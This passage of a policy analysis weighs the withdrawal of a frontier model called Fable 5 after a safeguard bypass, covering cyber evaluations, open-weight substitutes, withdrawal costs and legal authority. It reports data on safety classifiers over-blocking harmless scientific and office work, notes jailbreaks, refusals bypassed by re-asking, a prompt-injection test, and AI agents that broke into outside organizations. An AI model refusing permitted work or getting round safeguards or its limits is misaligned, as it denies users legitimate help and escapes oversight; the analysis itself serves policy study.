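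British and American testers also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones." A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Of the two most reliable, one completed the whole attack in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven.

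For an unskilled person who already has a foothold in a weakly defended network, the model could raise the chance of success by well over 50 percentage points, compared with five in the worked example. But the simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The simulation may resemble a small business with old software, but probably not a large bank. Real companies vary too much for a single value of *u* to describe them all.

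### The substitutes that anyone can download

An attacker who loses access to one model can turn to an open-weight model or to another company's hosted model. A hosted model is a substitute only if the attacker can get past its safeguards, so a withdrawal prevents less misuse when other companies' safeguards are weak. FAR.AI's $58 universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is an example of such weakness, although Grok is an equal substitute only for tasks it does as well as the withdrawn model.

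Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. The most recent cyber comparison, from October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the gap at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months in July. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. With a gap of six to seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Fable 5 was in June would arrive in December 2026 or January 2027. But AISI warned that past gaps may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

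When the leading models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis's general index, but it scored 51 on that index and Fable 5 scored 60. The next major open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but never gained full control of a target program on ExploitBench, where the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

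Z.ai then narrowed the gap sharply. The model card for *GLM-5.3* states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training, and that its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected." eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. CAISI's score for Mythos Preview was 57.2%, so by August an open-weight model had nearly reached the level that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release in April. CAISI ran its own version of the test, so its score may not be fully comparable with GLM-5.3's, and Epoch AI's estimate of a longer gap, which draws on many tests, is a safer guide. But GLM-5.3 is good enough to do damage. Epoch AI researchers used it to build working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published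 but not yet shipped to users.

Attackers can cheaply make up for some of the remaining gap by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 for a 90% chance of success, compared with two using the best closed model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt on such a network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 attempts at a similar price would cost about $1,000. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders. Repetition may also be useless for tasks that a model cannot do at all, such as taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Kimi K3 cannot do.

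These models carry some safeguards, but the safeguards do little against a serious attacker:

- **GLM-5.2** refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests. It never refused to develop exploits in the ten tasks that did not state a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.
- **DeepSeek V4-Pro**, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks. The testers got around this by asking again.
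- **Kimi K3** attempted both exploit development and offensive operations without its safeguards stopping it.
- **GLM-5.3** came with request screening, monitoring and training to refuse malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen, but these are hard to enforce on downloaded copies.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay was the company's last chance to limit access to the model.

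For biology, good substitutes may be more common than the worked example assumes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, compares 13 open models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31%. Much of what a novice could learn from a closed model is probably available from these models. Novices don't need powerful computers to use them, because companies host open-weight models online. But guiding a project for months is different from answering questions, and these figures don't show how well open models do that compared with Fable 5. A substitute share of 50% is still defensible for sustained help, but it is probably too low for basic knowledge.

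### When substitutes make a withdrawal pointless

The argument from substitutes is correct for some withdrawals. If every attacker has an equally good alternative, *s* is 100% and the formula gives zero harm prevented, however severe the attacks. The public evidence suggests that the Amazon technique in June 2026 was close to this case, because several other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Withdrawing Fable 5 over that technique alone probably prevented very little harm.

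If officials were right that the bypass opened up Mythos-level abilities, the withdrawal could have prevented more misuse. With those abilities, Fable 5 would have been well ahead of any model that people could download for all 18 days it was offline. An attacker who wanted to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software would have had no equally capable open-weight substitute.

A withdrawal can prevent a lot of harm even when most attackers have an equal substitute. Suppose that 1,990 of the 2,000 cyberattacks are ordinary crimes, for which 95% of attackers have an equal substitute. The other ten are attempts on well-defended targets, where a success would cost $500 million and only 20% of attackers have an equal substitute. With the other terms unchanged, the withdrawal saves about $1 million from the ordinary crimes and $20 million from the other ten, or about five times as much in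 total as in the first example. The attackers who most need the best model will also find it hardest to replace, so an estimate based on typical crime can be far too low.

While Fable 5's safeguards hold, a weaker model without safeguards may be the better tool for an attacker, and withdrawing Fable 5 would change little. If the safeguards fail broadly, Fable 5 becomes the better tool. A broad failure therefore raises *p* and lowers *s*, which makes a withdrawal more valuable than the change in either term alone would suggest.

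The longer a withdrawal lasts, the less misuse each additional month prevents. If open-weight models are six months behind, attackers have no substitute for the leading model at any point in a three-week withdrawal. A permanent withdrawal has most of its effect in the first six months, after which attackers can download an equivalent. A developer that debates for three months therefore loses half of the period in which a withdrawal would help. The newer Fable 5.2 still has a lead, but withdrawing the original Fable 5 today would achieve much less than in June.

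The argument fails as a rule for every developer, even when it is right about one model. In the cyber example, 80% of attackers have an equal substitute. Suppose that 50% of all attackers would have to use one of two rival hosted models and 30% could use an open-weight one. Withdrawing the first model alone would prevent $4 million of the $20 million in harm. If all three companies withdrew their models, they would prevent $14 million of harm from the same attackers. If each company keeps its model in service because acting alone achieves little, all $14 million of that harm still occurs.

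Reflection AI applied this argument when it released Beam in November 2026 under a "marginal risk" framework, in which it tried to ensure the release would add no risk beyond what already existed. It rated Beam's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as limited, partly because comparable open-weight models were already available. Beam came first on the pathogen test, but four other models were within one percentage point, so the comparison is fair. But Beam now becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the last and every developer considered 10% negligible, the danger would nearly double after seven releases.

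Anthropic's February report partly addresses this problem. It considers both the marginal risk that the company's models add to the risk from other developers' models and the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic judged both to be very low but not negligible. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model should estimate both, because the absolute risk shows whether it should also ask its competitors to act.

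Competitors that host their own models can join a withdrawal after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so any agreement has to come before it is released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, and proposed making openness depend on demonstrated safety. American policy still has a gap here, since the White House's voluntary review of frontier models did not appear to cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a government can take a closed model offline within hours but has no control over the release of a comparable open one six months later, it can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about six months.

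## What a withdrawal costs and how to weigh it

A withdrawal also takes the model away from people who would never misuse it. Users have to stop or change their work, defenders lose a tool for finding flaws, and researchers in biology and medicine may lose a tool for their work. The developer loses revenue, customers and some of its lead. The 18 days without Fable 5 in June 2026 provide the best evidence on these losses, but outsiders measured only traffic and some spending. The rest of the evidence is individual accounts, forecasts and assertions.

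### Users and the models they fell back on

After the shutdown, software that called Fable 5 received an error message in which Anthropic told developers to use Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was probably good enough for many tasks, but not for all. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a development project that had been making solid progress with Fable 5 and stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the work. The account is first-hand but covers only one project, and no published survey seems to show how common such cases were.

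Users had only three days to build on Fable 5 before the shutdown. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the shutdown's commercial effects, reports that the research firm Forrester judged direct losses to be limited for this reason. Companies would find it harder to give up a model they had used for six months.

The loss also depends on the task and the next-best model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 allows a rough estimate of what users would lose if they had to switch to the cheaper Opus 5.

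| Kind of work (benchmark) | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| Business tasks across several apps (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| Technical work at the command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Conversations about health (HealthBench) | 66.7% | 67.1% |

A computational scientist would lose a great deal from a withdrawal, but nothing measurable would change for someone asking about a symptom. The gap between a withdrawn model and its alternatives can also close quickly. Opus 5 came out in late July and outscored the original Fable 5 on all four tests, so many users would have lost very little if Fable 5 had been withdrawn in August.

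The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies with an export-controlled model in their tools or agents might also have to stop foreign employees from using it, even indirectly. Customers abroad waited longer for the strongest version because Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organizations when it launched in September.

Some people concluded that they should depend less on hosted American models. ICT Business quotes an analyst at the data company GlobalData who saw growing interest among influencers on X in models that run on local hardware, partly because of worries about state control. Interest expressed online does not show how many people switched to local models.

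### Defenders and biologists

Security professionals objected most strongly. By the time Fable 5 returned, over 300 had signed the open letter against the controls, according to corsummit.netlify.app (2026). They argued that taking the best tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing. But nobody has published a count of the flaws that went undetected or the attacks that followed.

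At Project Glasswing's spring pace of about 220 serious flaws found a day, a rough estimate is that the 14 days without Mythos 5 would have delayed the discovery of about 3,100 flaws, assuming the project's partners had no comparable model. But open-source maintainers were confirming only about two patches a day, or roughly 30 in two weeks, and they could work through their backlog of reports without the model. The loss was probably larger than 30 patches, because companies also repair their own products, but far smaller than the figure of 3,100 suggests.

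Biologists lost almost nothing in the June withdrawal because Fable 5 already blocked nearly all of their questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

Biologists would now lose much more from a withdrawal that included the restricted models. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders, which are molecules that attach to a target in the body. Designing them is the first step in developing many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the model's designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory without the model would need three to five times as many tests to get the same number of working binders.

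### What Anthropic lost

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's order, and then recovered. Annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Weiss Ratings, in *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, doubts that the order had a visible effect, because customers cannot become dependent on a product in three days and two readings so far apart cannot isolate the cause. Hammond gives no figure for June, so readers cannot settle the disagreement.

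His other figures give a rough ceiling on the loss. In August, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools among 70,000 companies that the payments firm Ramp tracks. If that share held for all of Anthropic's customers, Fable 5 would have brought in about $20 million a day, or $350 million over 18 days. The real loss was probably smaller, because Fable 5 had barely launched and many customers must have switched to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much. If all of them had switched and used it as much as they had used Fable 5, Anthropic would have lost about $10 million a day. But estimates of Fable 5's share differ widely. Vantage's *Model index* put it at 28.4% of spending on models from all companies for part of August.

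The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* found that Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%, and the study concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

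The figures do not really support that conclusion. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the shutdown at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would have attracted users anyway. Google and DeepSeek had no model withdrawn, yet between the first and last weeks of June they lost 3.2 and 6.8 percentage points of traffic share, compared with 1.5 for Anthropic. Total traffic also grew, so Anthropic handled roughly a fifth more at the end of June than in the week before it released Fable 5. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most businesses, so their behavior probably overstates switching elsewhere.

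Anthropic may have lost more goodwill through how it brought the model back. On Hacker News and Reddit, anger at the government peaked on 12 June. By 2 July, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, complaints about Anthropic had overtaken it. Users objected to coding requests now being sent to Opus 4.8 and to new limits on their use of Fable 5.

Investors' losses were mostly hypothetical. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central forecast for Anthropic, but the low end of its range for the company's market value after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the order ended. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the central forecast date, so the shutdown does not seem to have delayed the listing much.

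### The cost of stricter filters

A developer can often avoid a withdrawal by making its misuse classifiers block more, but this disrupts ordinary users every day. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The researchers who objected in June to the hidden limits in Anthropic's Fable 5 included safety experts who usually side with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined a visible version of the limits.

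The best measurement of over-blocking comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. Fable's cyber classifiers still interrupted some of them, and the weaker fallback model that took over did worse.

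The 5.1-point gap is imprecise because each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. The gap is probably real, as paddo says, because both versions attempted the same tasks and the cause is known. But Anthropic attributes it to "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards," so the safeguards customers use may lower the score less. The gap between the original Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was only about three points, even though Fable 5 had blocked more harmless work.

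Over-blocking affects office work too. Toolathlon is a test with no attackers that includes office, e-commerce and data-analysis tasks. On this test, the safeguards sent 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts to a fallback model and ended four others, affecting almost 5% of attempts in total.

Fallbacks that protect the public from a user's misuse can also make that user more vulnerable to prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the model will read. paddo cites a test in which Fable 5.1's safeguards passed 64% of requests to a weaker model. None of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself led to a successful attack, but some of the weaker model's did. The test was deliberately hostile, so ordinary users would see far fewer fallbacks.

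The safeguards lower Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench by 5.1 points, and users who switched to Opus 5 would lose another 3.5. These users may therefore lose more from a filter that runs all year than from a two-week withdrawal, though the filter also protects the public all year. A developer that expects to repair its classifier within days could reasonably prefer a short withdrawal to months of blocking many harmless requests.

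### Whether profit favors keeping the model online

Some employees fear that executives will put profit first when safety becomes expensive. A withdrawal would be a hard test for those executives, because the developer loses revenue immediately and may never know whether the withdrawal prevented an attack.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares, concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. *The State of AI* explains why a company might do this. Describing the risks as Anthropic's own staff do would give plaintiffs' lawyers a filed admission that its product may be catastrophically dangerous, though understating them would produce a filing that a current research lead's public statements contradict.

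Developers also face a more ordinary pressure to keep customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it cut prices, relaxed its data retention rule and reduced safeguard interventions on the same day, and Axios described the package as a way to retain customers. The new classifiers may be as safe as the old ones. But customers notice when a classifier blocks a harmless request and don't see the attacks it stops, so their complaints push developers toward looser filters.

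There are also commercial reasons to be careful. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, so even a $350 million loss would be about 0.3% of that. Warnings about danger may also help sales. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," or advertising its products' power by calling them dangerous.

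Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced the six-week training delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This single price movement is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, and new shares often swing widely. Some investors may also have been reacting to weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The delay took no product off the market, so we can infer little from it about how investors would respond to a withdrawal.

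After the June shutdown, however, the price of a contract tied to Anthropic's expected value fell 3.7% to about $1,627, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*. But traders held only about $8.6 million in these contracts, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown of Fable*. A few traders could therefore have moved the price. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on the same day, across many safety announcements.

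### A break-even calculation

One way to weigh these costs is to ask how large the danger must be to justify them. Let *C* be the cost of a day's withdrawal, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *r* the amount by which the withdrawal reduces that day's chance of a catastrophe. The two sides balance when

*r* = *C* / *L*

Because *r* is a reduction, it leaves out attackers who would succeed with another model.

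Suppose withdrawing a model costs users $40 million a day in slower or worse work, even after they switch to another model, and delayed security repairs cost another $10 million. This $50 million total excludes the developer's lost revenue, because most of that money stays with customers or goes to a rival. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, and each death is valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. The withdrawal then breaks even if it reduces the daily chance of catastrophe by one in 200,000. For a cyberattack that causes $200 billion in damage, the break-even reduction is one in 4,000.

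Whether a withdrawal is worthwhile depends partly on how long it lasts. The table assumes that switching everyone to another model and back costs $300 million regardless of the withdrawal's length, and that after 180 days an open-weight model gives attackers as much help as the withdrawn one. It uses the $10 trillion catastrophe, and all the dollar figures are invented.

| Withdrawal | Total cost | Days of protection | Break-even daily reduction |
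|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, while the developer repairs the safeguards | $1 billion | 14 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Indefinite, counted over one year, with no replacement for users | $18.6 billion | 180 | 1 in 97,000 |
| Indefinite, with an equally good and safer replacement after 90 days | $4.8 billion | 180 | 1 in 375,000 |

An indefinite withdrawal is hard to justify if attackers find a replacement before users do, because each further year would cost another $18 billion and protect nobody. But if users get a safe replacement first, they stop losing anything while the public stays protected, so a much smaller danger would justify withdrawal. Ninety days is a realistic wait for a model of equal ability, since Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 by 12 weeks. The new model would count as a replacement only if its safeguards were good enough for its own abilities.

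In the earlier biological example, a month's withdrawal prevented five expected deaths, a daily reduction of about one in six million. That is about 40 times too small to justify the two-week withdrawal. If the model added 100 times as much risk, which is within the range of uncertainty for biology, the withdrawal would be clearly worthwhile. Deciding whether to withdraw the model requires a better estimate of the risk, but the calculation shows how large the risk would have to be to justify it.

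A developer that considered only its own money would tolerate more danger. Suppose it loses $20 million a day by withdrawing a model, and a catastrophe would at worst wipe out the company's whole value. Anthropic was worth $965 billion shortly before the June order, according to Fortune (2026). At that value, the developer's break-even reduction in risk is about one in 48,000 a day, compared with one in 200,000 for society before switching costs. If withdrawal reduces the risk by an amount between those two figures, the developer is better off keeping the model on sale even though the public would be better off with it offline.

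### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes a monetary value for deaths from misuse but not for deaths that the model might help prevent. If a two-week withdrawal caused an equal delay to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year, about 38 more people would die. Most drug projects would be delayed by less than two weeks, because researchers could do other work in the meantime, but the additional deaths could add up across many projects.

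It also treats a million deaths in one pandemic as a million times as bad as one death. Many people would consider the pandemic worse, because it could also destroy institutions and leave fewer people able to recover. It also doesn't account for who bears each harm. Users accept some risk of interruption when they build on a hosted model, while most victims of a pandemic would not have agreed to any risk from it.

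A short withdrawal also gives testers time to learn how serious a jailbreak is, and that time is more valuable when they can find out in days. But repeated withdrawals may drive users to open-weight models. The June traffic data are too confounded to show how strong that effect is.

The calculation's largest omission is that a developer could usually tighten its filters instead of withdrawing the model. So far it has compared withdrawal only with doing nothing. Suppose that stricter filters would remove 80% of the danger for two weeks, at a tenth of the cost of withdrawal. Withdrawing the model would then cost another $900 million to remove the remaining 20%. To justify that extra cost, the total danger would have to be about one in 31,000 a day, more than four times the level that justified withdrawal when the only alternative was doing nothing.

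## Who may order a withdrawal and by what process

In June 2026, the official with the authority to order a withdrawal was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who used a law designed to keep American goods and technical knowledge from foreign adversaries. That law contains no guidance on how to judge a misuse classifier. European Union officials can take a model off the market under a law written for AI models, but they have not reported using that power. California and New York require developers to report some incidents but leave the decision to withdraw a model to the developer.

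### How export controls reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Administration Regulations, which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When a license requirement applies, a company needs the department's approval before it sends the item to a foreign buyer, and officials may refuse or set conditions. A manufacturer can store its goods while it waits, but a hosted model answers requests continuously, so for Fable 5 the requirement worked as a ban until the department granted a license or lifted the requirement.

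Most license requirements come from published rules, but the department can also write privately to a company to say that a certain kind of transaction now needs a license. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular customers. The June letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

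Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One covers exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is a poor match for an order that also shut out Canadian programmers. The other fits better, because it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in his letter, Gizmodo reported, so Anthropic could not tell from it what to fix.

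Access inside the United States counted as an export because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents are exempt, so the order applied to an engineer on a work visa but not to one with a green card.

The government's case is weakest on whether using a model counts as a "release" of technology. Fable 5's users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about the technology itself, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Officials could reply that distillation gives a foreign laboratory much of the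 model's ability. But the deemed export rule does not cover the compiled version of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions why the possibility of copying should count for a model when it does not count for ordinary software.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises a different theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks, so a working exploit written by Fable 5 might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any such answers. Rozenshtein adds that, on this theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were failing to stop the dangerous answers, so a court would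 have to decide whether they were failing, which the two sides argued over in June.

Congress has also acted as if this power did not exist. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein called the legal basis for the June order plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which draws on the letter, calls the basis novel and uncertain. The essay's judgment seems better as applied to ordinary users, although a control on sending the weights themselves abroad would have a much stronger legal basis.

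Critics also doubted that export controls could work on software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that these controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The argument holds for open-weight models, but a hosted model runs on the developer's servers, which are a chokepoint, and Anthropic's shutdown took only hours.

A more serious practical problem is that nationality has little to do with misuse. The order did not cover American criminals with a jailbreak, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the next order of this kind would let American attackers keep using the model.

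### What review Anthropic could have sought

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone directly and adversely affected by such an action has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. The Under Secretary can refuse a hearing and need only decide "within a reasonable time," and the decision is final within the department. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. An appeal in June would have gone to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who later defended the order before Congress, and would have asked him to overrule his superior, Lutnick, who had sent the letter.

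Companies have less recourse in court against export control decisions than against most federal agency actions. They normally challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Congress exempted most export control functions from that act, including its sections on judicial review (GovInfo, *Title 50*). A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. If the government relies on classified evidence, it may show the evidence to the judge without showing the company. Judges may still resist a broad reading of the exemption. Lawyers quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) expected courts to decide for themselves the limits of a related exemption for foreign affairs.

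Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, relied on developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little left to block.

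Anthropic did not join the lawsuit, and said it was grateful for the administration's partnership in resolving the matter. It had good reasons to negotiate, since an appeal could have taken months and the company needed the same officials to approve its return. But because the dispute ended in a deal, nobody obtained a ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he still treated access by foreign employees as a deemed export, and his department could use the same theory again.

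### The European Union's recall power

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission act directly. Under *Article 93*, in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." As the Act defines these terms for AI systems, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also disables what customers already have, so switching off a hosted model for existing users is closer to a recall.

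Article 93 sets a surprisingly loose condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate." By contrast, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning roughly one large enough to affect the whole EU. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall anyway. But a provider still cannot tell in advance from Article 93 which jailbreak would lead to a recall.

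In practice the Commission would normally work through several steps, which its AI Office carries out:

1. The AI Office talks to the provider informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these technical dialogues the "first tool of choice."
2. It formally requests documents and information.
3. It evaluates the model, for which it can appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code.
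4. It may open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case.
5. It requests a measure, up to and including a recall.

A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). EU product law, which the AI Act applies here, normally gives providers at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure. In urgent cases, the hearing comes afterward. Providers can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

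These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them on Fable 5 in June. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

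Regnier was answering a question about unauthorized actions by OpenAI's agents, not about jailbreaks. The most advanced EU inquiry has the same focus. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent information requests to the two companies after their models broke into outside organizations, because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

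Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), but it would clearly cover a jailbreak of a product on sale in Europe. The greater obstacle to a recall is the EU AI Office's limited capacity. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030. If the office has to rely on the developer's account of a jailbreak, it will find it hard to justify a recall against the developer's objections.

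### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to take a model offline.

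It may not even require a report of a serious jailbreak. The incidents it lists mostly involve harm that has already happened, such as injuries caused by stolen model weights, or a model deceiving its developer. A researcher who shows that a classifier is useless but hurts no one has probably not caused a reportable incident.

SB 53 affects withdrawal indirectly, by requiring developers to follow their own published frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions could face a million-dollar penalty for keeping it online when those conditions are met. That penalty is small compared with the revenue at stake, and the rule also gives companies a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

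New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban might have supported a court order against a model already on sale. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's, so both states require reports but not withdrawals.

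Reporting duties also depend on definitions that can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. It would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In August the bill was still pending, and Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. Otherwise, it will lapse in early January and its supporters will have to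 reintroduce it. The requirement would change little for a hosted model like Fable 5, which Anthropic could already switch off within hours. In June there was no agreed rule for when to do so.

Another proposal, a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of frontier developers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the bill would override state and local laws on developing AI but preserve those on deploying it. States might therefore still be able to give themselves the power to withdraw a model.

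### Who should decide

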